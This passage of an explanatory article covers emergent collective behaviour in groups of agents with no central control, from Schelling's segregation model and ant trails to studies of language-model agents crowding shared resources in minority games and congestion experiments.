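# Collective behaviour in populations of autonomous agents without central control

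## What does it mean for a group pattern to emerge with no one in charge?

Collective behaviour is behaviour that belongs to a group as a whole, such as a traffic jam, the turn of a flock, an ant trail or a run on a bank. Biologists, economists, physicists and computer scientists have all studied it, often in groups that nobody commands. The subject now includes artificial intelligence, because many separate people and companies run autonomous AI programs that interact in markets and on networks without a common manager.

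An agent is anything that observes part of its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Birds, drivers, rules in a simulation and AI systems are all agents. Some authors, including van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) in the graduate textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, reserve the word for things that learn from the results of their actions. The wider sense also covers simulated counters that never learn. An agent has only local information, which may cover its neighbours or the messages it has received but not the state of the whole group. A group is decentralised when no member and no outside controller tells the others what to do. An emergent pattern is a regularity of the whole group that appears in no single agent's rules or instructions.

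"Emergent" means only that interaction among the agents produces the pattern. In simple cases, anyone can follow the process move by move with pencil and paper.

A pattern can form without a leader and still not be self-organised. Workers of the termite *Macrotermes subhyalinus* wall in their queen at a roughly constant distance from her body. The queen gives off a pheromone (a chemical signal), and the workers drop soil only where its concentration falls within a certain range, so the way the pheromone spreads around her determines the chamber's shape. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, in a 1997 review of self-organisation in social insects, call this a template. In self-organisation, the structure comes from interactions among the insects. It usually needs a minimum number of individuals and can settle into any of several stable states, whereas a template needs no minimum and leads to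 one result.

### Schelling's row of stars and zeros

In the late 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know how much of the racial segregation in American cities could come from individual choices alone, leaving aside organised discrimination and differences of income. *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (Schelling, 1971) uses a row of 35 stars and 35 zeros in random order. Each symbol's neighbours are the four nearest symbols on each side, or fewer near the ends of the row. A symbol counts as content if at least half of its neighbours match it. The symbols take turns from left to right, and a discontented symbol moves to the nearest point where it would be content and is inserted between two others. The rule takes no account of later moves.

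With + for a star, the left end of the row changes like this in the first three moves:

```
at the start        0+000++0+00++ ...
after three moves   00000++++00++ ...
```

The star in second place has one star among its five neighbours, so it moves. It passes six symbols and stops where two of its four neighbours on each side are stars. The star in sixth place now has three stars among its eight neighbours, one too few, so it moves to the nearest acceptable gap, right beside the first star that moved. The star that was next to it follows for the same reason. Then a zero to the right of the four stars moves left past all of them and joins the other zeros.

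At the start, 26 of the 70 symbols were discontented, meaning that fewer than half of their neighbours matched them. After each had had a turn to move, eight others were discontented because their neighbours had changed. After a second round, none were, and the row had formed six solid blocks of 6 to 16 symbols. On average, 81.5 per cent of a symbol's neighbours now matched it, though the rule required only 50. Thirty symbols had no neighbours of the other type.

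The threshold did not force this, because a thoroughly mixed row would also have met it. In a strictly alternating row, +0+0+0, exactly half of each symbol's neighbours are of its own type (leaving aside the ends), but the moves don't lead to that arrangement. Schelling tried other random rows and usually got about six blocks averaging twelve members, whatever the order of moves. He then put 138 counters on a board of 13 by 16 squares, counting the eight surrounding squares as the neighbourhood and keeping the threshold at one half. The share of like neighbours rose from about half to four-fifths for the stars and five-sixths for the zeros.

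Mild preferences can produce segregation that stays local, although people often retell this result as "mild preferences lead to total segregation". Brandt, Immorlica and colleagues (2012) proved this in *An Analysis of One-Dimensional Schelling Segregation* for a ring where discontented members of opposite types swap places and the threshold is again one half. Let *w* be the number of neighbours each member takes into account on either side. In an unbroken run of *w* + 1 members of one type, everybody has at least *w* matching neighbours out of 2*w*, whatever lies beyond the run, so none of them will ever move again. They call such a run a firewall. With high probability, firewalls of both types form fairly close to any given spot, and each limits how far the other type can spread. The average block length therefore depends on *w* and not on the size of the population, so a ring of a million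 members ends up with blocks about as long as those in a ring of ten thousand.

Lowering the threshold a little makes the blocks longer, which most people would not guess. *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (2015) recounts that in one dimension, block size grows only in proportion to *w* at a threshold of one half, but exponentially in *w* at any threshold between 0.3531 and 0.5. Robert Kleinberg, one of the four who proved the firewall result, told Brian Hayes that more tolerant members form fewer firewalls early on, so the runs that do start go further before anything stops them. Hayes reported this explanation in *The Math of Segregation* (American Scientist, 2013).

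Very intolerant agents can fail to segregate. Hayes ran a grid version of the model in which each unhappy agent jumps to a random vacant square. Patches of colour grew at thresholds up to about 0.75. At higher thresholds, the agents moved about frantically and the colours stayed mixed, even though none of the agents were satisfied.

So we cannot predict the group's pattern from the individual rule by intuition. Schelling also concluded that an observer usually cannot infer individual motives from the pattern. Researchers have since run experiments on whether tests of single AI agents can predict what a group of them will do. Hayes worries that the model is fragile, since small changes in who may move where can alter the outcome a great deal. The model also leaves out the laws and institutions that one group uses to shut out another. Schelling himself allowed that individual choice might rank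 only third among the causes of segregation. His row shows that individual choices *can* produce separation, but it is much weaker evidence of how much of the separation in a real city they did produce.

### Feedback, and marks left in the environment

When a star leaves a stretch of zeros, the stars still there have one fewer matching neighbour and become more likely to leave. Where it arrives, other stars become more likely to stay. This is positive feedback, in which a change makes further change in the same direction more likely. Negative feedback makes it less likely. Positive feedback makes small accidents grow into a pattern, and unless something checks it, the growth continues until it runs out of room or members.

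In many ant species, an ant that has found food lays pheromone on its way home, and other ants tend to take the more strongly marked path. Bonabeau and colleagues describe an experiment in which a bridge with two equally long branches joins a nest to a food source. The first ants choose at random, and by chance a few more take one branch. Their pheromone draws other ants onto it, which add their own. The colony ends up favouring that branch although it is no better than the other.

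If one branch is shorter, the colony mostly picks it, and no ant has to compare the two. The first ants to get back took the short branch both ways, so it has the stronger trail when the next ants set out. The same mechanism can trap a colony on the long branch. When experimenters opened the short branch only after a trail had built up on the long one, trail-following alone could not move the ants to the short one. The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, does better because an ant halfway along the long branch often detects that it is heading the wrong way and turns round.

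Crowding supplies the negative feedback. Grüter, Schürch and colleagues (2012), in *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants*, gave six colonies of *Lasius niger* a T-shaped path with an identical syrup feeder at each end. They varied only the number of feeding holes, each big enough for up to eight ants. With 9 or 27 holes per feeder, there was room for all the ants, and the colonies concentrated on one feeder. In 11 of 12 of these trials, the feeder that led after five minutes also had more ants over the full two hours. With one hole per feeder, the ants split almost evenly. Only ants that have fed lay pheromone, so a full feeder stops gaining recruits. Crowding also let the colonies change early choices. When a feeder with three times as many holes was introduced 15 minutes late, most of the foragers could still switch to it.

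The same insects following the same habits can produce quite different group patterns. According to *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour*, as the flow of ants from the nest rises, a colony goes from random choice to a single trail and then, once the food sources become crowded, to two trails.

The ants don't need to meet, because one ant can respond to a trace that another left, perhaps long after the first has gone. The French biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé named this kind of coordination stigmergy in 1959, from the Greek words for "mark" and "work", after watching termites build. At first, *Macrotermes* workers drop soil pellets soaked in pheromone in no particular place. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its smell prompts workers to add more pellets, and a pillar rises. If there are too few builders, the pheromone fades between visits and no pillar forms. Adding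 termites can therefore turn scattered pellets into pillars without any change in how each termite behaves.

Marks can repel as well as attract. Pharaoh's ants put a "no entry" pheromone on unrewarding branches, and *The Bayesian superorganism* suggests that this pheromone may keep an attractive trail from growing too strong. Wiki editors also coordinate by stigmergy, since each responds to the page as the last one left it. Programs that share files or a database can coordinate this way without exchanging messages.

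### Three kinds of artificial agent

Researchers who want to watch patterns form under controlled conditions build the agents themselves. The oldest method is to write down a fixed rule, as Schelling did. Fixed rules take little computation, even when run by the thousand, and are easy to inspect. They also let an experimenter change one thing that can't be changed in nature. Grüter and colleagues, for instance, also simulated 500 ants and varied how fast the pheromone evaporated. They found that the simulated colony could switch to better food even when the old trail did not fade. Such a simulation can prove that a rule is enough to produce a pattern, but not that real ants or real house-hunters follow that rule.

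In reinforcement learning, a program learns its rule of behaviour instead of having a researcher write it. After each action, the program receives from its environment a new situation and a number, the reward, that grades the result. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program so that actions that led to high rewards become more frequent. The resulting map from situations to actions is called a policy. Trained policies show what behaviour a set of incentives favours when nobody has scripted it, including strategies the researcher did not think of. The researcher still chooses the rewards, and the findings hold for those rewards. When several agents learn together, each is part of the others' environment, so a good action can become a bad one as the others improve. As a result, the agents' skills can be narrow, and their policies may do badly with partners they did not train with.

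A language-model agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) run in a loop so that it can take actions, usually with memory and tools. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term "harness" for the code around the model that assembles prompts, calls tools and tracks the current state. Unlike agents that follow fixed rules, these agents can bargain, make promises and draw on general knowledge about people. Researchers have let groups of them interact on their own in simulated worlds.

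Van Duijn and colleagues report a comparison of learned policies and language-model agents in Hanabi, a card game in which each player must work out what a partner believes. Programs trained by reinforcement learning scored almost perfectly, while the best language-model agent, built on GPT-4-turbo, reached about half the maximum score. The trained programs did much worse with unfamiliar partners, but the language-model agents did not. GPT-4-turbo and these scores are now long out of date, but the comparison shows how much an experiment's results can depend on the choice of agent.

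Language-model agents are the hardest of the three to draw conclusions from. A model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment it is taking part in. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change its behaviour, and a small difference in one agent's output can affect every later exchange, so that two runs of the same set-up diverge. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that when a group does well, the cause may be the interaction, the prompts that assign the roles, or merely the extra computing that several agents use. They are also wary of words such as "teamwork" and "discussion", because their human meanings may not apply to the simulation.

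### Payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Ants in one colony mostly work towards the same end, but drivers, traders and AI agents run by different owners often don't. Their behaviour can be studied with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It gives each agent a payoff, a number for how good an outcome is for that agent. In the best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, without a binding agreement. In each cell, A's payoff comes first.

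| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, and since the table is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, though both could have had 3 by cooperating.

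Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation isn't one, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent does better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. Social dilemmas can involve anywhere from two agents to millions. They don't require malice or stupidity, since better reasoning about one's own payoff in a single round makes an agent more certain to defect.

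An equilibrium is not necessarily bad, and a game may have several. If contentment is the payoff, Schelling's finished row is an equilibrium because everybody is content and so nobody gains by moving. The alternating row is another. The definition of an equilibrium does not determine which of the two a population will reach, if either, so one has to follow the moves to find out.

Payoffs also make experiments harder to interpret. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, a language-model agent that defects in a prisoner's dilemma may be poor at coordinating, or it may have worked out that defecting gives it a higher payoff. Games in which all players share the same payoff avoid this ambiguity, because no player ever has a reason to defect.

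## Why do agents that share a limited resource overload it?

When agents share a resource such as a road, the best choice for each depends on how many others make the same choice, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma an agent does better by defecting whatever the other does. A resource is overloaded when demand exceeds its capacity in a given round. Unlike an overfished sea, a road or a radio channel has its full capacity again in the next round, so overload can recur indefinitely without depleting the resource.

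### A forecast that fails when everyone believes it

El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, used to have Irish music on Thursday nights and was unpleasant when crowded. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses it to pose a problem. Each week, a hundred people decide independently whether to go. The evening is worth it if no more than 60 turn up, and they know only the attendance in earlier weeks. If there were one correct way to forecast attendance, everybody would use it. A forecast of 40 would then bring all 100 to the bar, and a forecast of 80 would keep them all at home. Any forecast that everyone shares and acts on turns out wrong, however carefully people reason.

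Arthur gave his simulated people a variety of forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the past month", and each person used whichever of their own rules had recently been most accurate. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60 because of negative feedback among the rules. If 70 per cent of the rules in use predict a crowd for a while, only about 30 people go, which counts against those rules and favours the ones that predict about 30. Agents with no common plan can therefore match capacity on average and still overload the bar on many nights. People seem to behave similarly. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments in which people decide whether to enter a market with limited room. The number of entrants settles near capacity, although any one person's choices stay hard to predict.

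In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997), Challet and Zhang reduced the problem to the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Each player holds a few lookup tables. A table lists which side to choose for every possible record of the last *m* winning sides. With *m* = 3, a table has eight entries, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. The player uses whichever of its tables would have won most often so far.

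Such players can do better or worse than if they tossed coins, depending more on how varied their tables are than on how good any single table is. When memory is short there are few distinct tables, so many players hold the same or similar ones and choose the same side. *Evolution in Minority Games I. Games with a Fixed Strategy Space* describes this as a maladaptive phase, in which the record of past winning sides contains nothing that could help the tables predict the next one. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players beat coin tossing when 2^(*m*+1) is roughly the number of players times the number of tables each of them holds. For 101 players with two tables each, that means a memory of six or seven rounds.

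### How much overload comes from chance alone?

Independent agents also overload a resource now and then by bad luck, so a claim that some agents coordinate badly needs a yardstick. Let *N* agents each request one unit per round with probability *p*, independently of one another, from a resource with capacity *C*. Average demand is then *Np*. Setting *p* = *C*/*N* makes it equal to *C*, and the chance of overload follows from counting cases:

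```
N = 3, C = 1, p = 1/3
no request       (2/3)^3               =  8/27
one request      3 x (1/3) x (2/3)^2   = 12/27
overload         1 - 20/27             =  7/27 = 25.9%

N = 4, C = 2, p = 1/2
three requests   4 x (1/2)^4           =  4/16
four requests    (1/2)^4               =  1/16
overload                               =  5/16 = 31.25%
```

These weighted coins match demand to capacity on average, but overload can still be common. If the four agents lower *p* to 1/4, overload falls to about 5 per cent, but on average half the capacity goes unused. A rota would avoid both overload and waste if the agents had a way to agree on one.

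In a large population, a small margin between average demand and capacity is enough to make overload rare. If 1,000 agents share a resource with a capacity of 500, and each uses it with probability *p* = 0.45, average demand is 450, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 16. Demand then exceeds 500 in fewer than one round in a thousand. This holds only if the agents choose independently.

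### What changes when agents choose alike

Let ρ be the correlation between the choices of any two agents, which is 0 if they choose independently and 1 if they always choose the same. The variance of total demand, meaning the square of its standard deviation, is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets grows with the population. For 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.1 multiplies the variance by about 101. The standard deviation rises tenfold to about 158, so a margin of 50 units gives little protection.

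Total demand varies more when agents act in blocs. If a request counts as +1 and a decision to hold back as −1, and each bloc acts together on its own fair coin flip, a bloc of *d* agents adds *d*² to the variance of the total. Seven agents in one bloc give a variance of 7² = 49, blocs of 3, 3 and 1 give 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, and seven separate agents give 7.

In *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Collective Dynamics in Competitive, Multi-Agent Populations and Networks*, Johnson and Hui explain the minority game in terms of opposing groups that cancel out. Each crowd of players who use the same table faces an "anticrowd" whose table prescribes the opposite, and only the difference between their sizes affects the total. *Theory of Collective Dynamics in Multi-Agent Complex Systems* gives the variance as the sum of the squares of these differences. A crowd of three, an anticrowd of three and a single agent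 would give (3 − 3)² + 1² = 1. This low variance makes demand steady, but the seven agents still produce three or four requests in every round, which always overloads a resource with a capacity of two. Demand can exceed capacity because it swings widely or because it is too high on average, and spreading out the agents' choices reduces only the swings.

### Language models that draw on one supply

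In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had language-model agents play this game in groups of three or four. They ran it 43 times, for 30 to 100 rounds each, with a total of 154 agent instances. Each agent's prompt contained *N*, *C*, the demand in recent rounds and one of six personality settings, such as optimist, risk-averse or neutral. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were language models. An agent scored +1 if it made a request when demand stayed within capacity or held back when demand exceeded capacity, and −1 otherwise.

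With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5 per cent of rounds. The smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) did so in 53.8 per cent. Agents that each decided by flipping a fair coin would overload it in 31.25 per cent. Mori and Johnson conclude that smarter agents can behave more stupidly because they form tribes.

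The coin is a questionable yardstick here, because the prompt told each agent to maximise its own score. Suppose that all four request with the same probability *p*. A request wins if at most one of the other three agents also requests, and holding back wins if all three do. No agent can gain by changing its own *p* when these two chances are equal:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = *p*³

The solution is *p* ≈ 0.65. At this Nash equilibrium, the system overloads in 56.8 per cent of rounds, slightly more often than it did with the smaller models. Permanent overload is also an equilibrium, with three agents always requesting and the fourth never doing so. If one of the three drops out alone, demand falls to two and that agent loses because it did not request. The scoring rule would therefore cause frequent overload even among agents that reasoned perfectly, but the larger models overloaded the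 system in more than 56.8 per cent of rounds.

It is unclear whether size explains the gap between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs also differ in personality settings and in how they added randomness, and they give no confidence intervals. In groups of three larger models with a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25 per cent when all were risk-averse to 89 per cent when all were optimists, so an uneven mix of personalities could easily produce a gap of 19 points.

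The "tribes" are statistical clusters. Mori and Johnson measured how each agent behaved, for instance how often it made requests and how long it went without success, and had an algorithm sort the agents into three types:

| Type | Share of agents | Rounds with a request | Longest run without success (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 84.5% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 58.6% | 10.6 rounds |
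| Conservative | 24.7% | 20.0% | 73.5 rounds |

Agents of one type came from many separate runs and never acted as a group. An agent's type largely followed its prompt. Nearly three-quarters of the agents with an optimist or trend-follower setting ended up opportunistic, and 58 per cent of the risk-averse ones ended up conservative. In groups where all three agents had the same personality, their choices were almost uncorrelated from round to round. The optimists overloaded the system because each of them asked for a unit nearly all the time, which required no coordination.

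Two of the reported figures are hard to reconcile. When four agents overload a capacity of two, at least three of them have made requests, so at an overload rate of 72.5 per cent, the average agent took part in an overload in at least 54 per cent of rounds. But the paper classifies 19 of the 20 larger-model agents from four-agent runs as aggressive, and agents of that type took part in an overload in only 20.6 per cent of rounds on average. If these are the same runs, as they appear to be, one of the figures must be wrong.

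### The ratio of capacity to population

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studies when more sophisticated agents produce worse collective outcomes, using seven agents that share a resource with a capacity *C* of one to six. The agents run six language models, one of which is used twice. The models have 124 to 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and none of them follows instructions or reasons in words. In each round, the model receives the recent demand figures as a string of digits and predicts the next digit. Separate code adds up the probabilities of all digits up to *C* to forecast whether demand will fit. Each agent also has a disposition, a number between 0 and 1. At 1 it follows the forecast, at 0 it does the reverse, and in between it mixes the two. The result sets the probability that the agent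 makes a request.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

1. identical agents that do not learn
2. identical agents that learn by adjusting their dispositions
3. agents with different models that do not learn
4. agents with different models that learn
5. agents with different models that learn and form groups

Johnson calculated the results for the first two levels and simulated the rest for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds. When capacity was less than about half the population, the first level overloaded least. Above that ratio, the fourth and fifth levels did best, with almost no overload. The crossover also appeared near *C*/*N* = 0.5 with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that this ratio determines whether sophistication helps or harms, and advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to install identical cheap software.

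The first level contains no working language model. Johnson builds its agents as independent coins with *p* = *C*/*N*, so their average demand equals capacity by construction. At the fourth and fifth levels, the dispositions start out evenly spread from 0 to 1. If the models' forecasts agree, the followers and the contrarians balance, and the average chance of a request is one half whatever the capacity. It is therefore worth working out what seven plain coins would do:

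| Capacity *C* | Overload if *p* = *C*/7 | Overload if *p* = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4% | 93.8% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 77.3% |
| 3 | 34.7% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35.9% | 22.7% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 6.3% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 0.8% |

The two columns cross between capacities of three and four, at about half the population. The agents that formed groups overloaded the system in 91.5 per cent of rounds at a capacity of one and hardly ever when capacity was ample, much like the fair coins. So the crossover appears whenever one compares agents tuned to the capacity with agents whose average demand stays near half the population, even without language models, learning or tribes. The ratio of capacity to population is still worth knowing before anyone deploys such agents, because their demand needs to be tuned to it.

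With 15 agents, forming groups itself reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at *C*/*N* = 0.40 but increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson attributes the reduction to smaller blocs. Identical agents that learn can merge into a bloc of seven, with a variance of 49, whereas the grouping agents usually split into blocs of 3, 3 and 1, with a variance of 19. However, he programmed the agents to build up loyalty to a group and, when that loyalty runs low, switch to the group whose dispositions are most like their own. He leaves open whether real devices would form groups unaided.

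Johnson also reports that some individuals do well while the system fails. At a capacity of one, followers at the fifth level won 84.2 per cent of rounds. But the paper uses the scoring rule from Mori and Johnson, which counts holding back during an overload as a win, and followers mostly hold back when the models predict a crowd. An agent that never made a request would win every overloaded round and never receive anything. In one of the paper's examples, monitors and pumps in a hospital ward share a wireless channel, and a monitor that wins by holding back has not sent its alert.

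### Newer models and larger groups

A cleaner comparison gives some support to the idea that stronger models crowd together more. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had eleven agents play the minority game, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the same neutral prompt and no personalities. A group of only Flash-Lite agents did about as well as if each had flipped a coin. The variance of the group's total vote, divided by the number of agents, was 1.00, the same as for fair coins, and each agent lost 0.26 points a round, compared with 0.25 for coins. In a group of only Pro agents, the average correlation between two agents' choices was 0.16, which raised the variance per agent to 2.59 and the loss to 0.40.

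A lone Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents had a small and uncertain advantage, but six Pro agents did worse than the five Flash-Lite agents they played against. Six of eleven agents are a majority, so the Pro agents lose whenever they all choose the same side. This is a pilot study, and the results for six and for eleven Pro agents rest on two runs each.

Strength does not always have this effect. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models one-round games without communication and told them that the other players ran the same model. When two players had to choose differently, several open-weight models came close to the worst possible result, and their size did not predict their scores. GPT-5.6 Luna came close to the best possible result in the same kind of game. In groups of four or more, most of the open-weight models did worse than the Nash equilibrium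 when sharing a congested resource, but the researchers did not test Luna in groups that large, to save money.

Similar choices aren't always harmful either. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) presented seven models with 64 trading situations and found that the more capable two models were, the more alike they traded, even after allowing for their common response to mispricing. In simulated markets, language-model traders pulled the price towards the asset's true value as long as their information was sound. When every trader read the same false commentary about that value, they shared an error that adding traders cannot average out, and pricing errors grew to five to seven times those of a market of random traders.

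*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads in each of 60 rounds. If *n* of the *N* drivers take a road, the trip lasts 20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes, so the average trip is 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and is expected to be 60.8 if each flips a coin. When the agents knew only their own past trips, almost all of them switched roads every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes. Telling them each round which road had been less crowded reduced the average to 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to follow this tip, about 96 per cent of the agents used the same road, and the average trip rose to 95 minutes.

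Each agent avoided the empty road because it expected the others to take it. The scoring rule cannot explain this jam, because the jam was not a Nash equilibrium. At a split of 47 to 3, a driver on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by switching while the others stayed put. Yet none of the ten populations escaped the jam within 100 rounds. The prompt asked all agents to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged the error.

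The size of the warning's effect depends on the model. The warning also lengthened trips for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but only by about three and five minutes respectively. When GPT-5.4 mini could reason before it answered, trips under the warning took 70 to 75 minutes. The newer GPT-6 Luna, which reasons by default, jammed one road even without the warning.

People played the same game in twelve groups of 20. Six groups got the tip and warning, and six got only travel times. Trips in both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as if 20 people had chosen their roads by flipping coins. Some people usually followed the report, others usually did the opposite, and they tended to keep to their habits. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes, and the agents' trips averaged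 80.

Giving agents more information about one another does not reliably help them. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, let ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, see more or fewer of one another's past choices. In an El Farol game, groups tended to do worse the more they saw. In games that reward matching choices, seeing more helped or made no difference.

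Agents that can communicate may still overcrowd a place. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside, and let nearby agents exchange messages. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. The agents did respond to crowding, as those inside chose to stay put 76.5 per cent of the time when the bar was comfortable and 42.4 per cent of the time when it was crowded.

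This crowding is weak evidence of a failure to coordinate, because the prompt set no goal or payoff, so an agent that put up with the crowd for the sake of company made no mistake. Agents tended to gather outside the bar before going in, but when Takata and colleagues changed the word "bar" to "library", the agents went in separately. The crowding may come as much from what GPT-4o has learned about bars as from the difficulty of sharing one.

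### Randomness as a safeguard

When agents collide because they reason alike, choosing at random could help, but language models are poor at this unaided. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to name, for example, a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. Averaged over 16 models, two copies of the same model agreed 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for two people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure, but this doesn't help if both copies pick the same obscure thing. Agreement fell when a model wrote out a long list and picked from it at random. It also fell when the two agents ran different models, and at a higher temperature, the setting that makes a model's output more variable. Even at extreme temperatures, the models were worse than people at giving different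 answers.

Giving an agent a random number is not enough if the agent can ignore it. Chong and colleagues added a private random number to each prompt, but the Pro agents chose the side that a simple coin rule would assign in only 58 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between their choices fell at two of the three group sizes tested, but the Pro agents did not regain an advantage over the weaker model. Mori and Johnson recommend a firmer arrangement, in which the language model sets the probability of a request and ordinary code makes the random draw.

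Agents may not need to randomise if they differ in other ways. When Ezaki and colleagues gave the warning to five of 20 agents and plain travel times to the rest, trips averaged 65 minutes, compared with 71 when no agents received the warning and 95 when all of them did.

The rule *p* = *C*/*N* may not prevent overload among agents with no common manager, because they may not know *C* or *N* and may have no reason to obey the rule. Suppose three agents share a capacity of one, and two of them keep to *p* = 1/3. Under the scoring rule of Mori and Johnson, the third wins with probability 4/9 if it makes a request and only 1/9 if it holds back, so it does best to request every time. The system then overloads in 5/9 of rounds, compared with 7/27 if all three followed the rule. Randomisation therefore works where one operator can build it into every agent. Elsewhere, it works only if something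 such as a toll gives agents a reason to hold back.

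## When do self-interested agents use up what they share?

Next year's fish are the offspring of those that this year's boats leave in the water, so a fish stock does not automatically refill each round as a road's capacity does. Economists call a fish stock a common pool resource because many users draw on it, it is hard to keep them out, and what one takes is gone for the others. In the standard model of a fishery, regrowth is slow when few fish are left to breed or when the stock nears the most the water can support, and it peaks when the stock is at half that capacity. If agents keep taking more each year than this maximum regrowth, the stock must eventually run out.

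### Three games with different temptations

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies three games in which each agent chooses between two actions every round.

In the public goods game, each agent has one unit, which it can keep or contribute. The contributions double in value, and all members share the result equally, including those who kept their unit. In the collective risk game, if at least half of the members contribute their unit, the group averts a disaster and every member gains 2. In the common pool game, agents harvest a stock. A restrained agent takes half of an equal share, and an intensive one takes a whole share.

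With *n* agents, *x* contributors and a stock of *S*, the payoffs in one round are:

| Game | Contribute, or restrain oneself | Free-ride, or extract intensively |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 2*x*/*n* | 2*x*/*n* + 1 |
| Collective risk, disaster averted | 2 | 3 |
| Collective risk, disaster not averted | 0 | 1 |
| Common pool | *S*/2*n* | *S*/*n* |

The public goods game is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. A contributor gets back 2/*n* of its unit, which is 50 per cent in a group of four and 3 per cent in a group of 64. Each agent does better by keeping its unit, whatever the others do, but everyone gets 2 units if all contribute and only 1 if nobody does.

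In the collective risk game, an agent does better by contributing only when the group is exactly one contributor short, in which case it gets 2 instead of 1. Otherwise, its contribution doesn't change the outcome and lowers its own payoff by one unit. Nobody contributing is a Nash equilibrium, and so is exactly half the group contributing, but agents that cannot communicate have no obvious way to decide which half.

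### How a stock runs down

In the common pool game, the choices of one round carry over into the next. Let *K* be the capacity of the stock and *c* the share of agents that restrain themselves. The harvest leaves *L* = *cS*/2, and the stock then regrows to

*L* + 2*L*(1 − *L*/*K*)

but never above *K*. Suppose that the stock starts full, at 100. If all agents restrain themselves, they leave 50, which grows by 2 × 50 × 0.5 = 50, so the stock is full again. If half of them extract intensively, they leave only 25. This grows by 2 × 25 × 0.75 = 37.5, and the next round starts at 62.5.

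| Agents extracting intensively | After one round | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A quarter | 84.4% | 74.9% | 68.5% |
| Half | 62.5% | 42.0% | 29.3% |
| All | 0% | | |

When a quarter of the agents extract intensively, the stock levels off at about 44 per cent, but when half do, it keeps shrinking towards nothing. Between the two is a tipping point, a size of minority above which the whole group moves to a different state. When the stock is low, what is left after the harvest roughly triples, so each round multiplies the stock by about 3*c*/2, where *c* is the share of agents who restrain themselves. A low stock therefore grows only if *c* is more than two-thirds.

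An agent gains more by overusing a shared resource in a larger group, because less of the damage falls on the agent itself. In a group of four, an agent that extracts intensively for 20 rounds while all the others restrain themselves takes 15 per cent more in total than if it had restrained itself too, and each of the others takes 42 per cent less. In a group of 64, it takes 97 per cent more, and each of the others loses less than 2 per cent.

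### Strategies that language models wrote as code

Asking a language model for a decision in every round gets expensive with hundreds of agents. Willis and colleagues therefore had each model describe a strategy once, in plain language, and then translate it into a short program that people can read before deploying it. The prompts asked for either a collective or a selfish strategy, with four synonyms for each, such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic". Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies of each kind for every game, for a total of 9,216.

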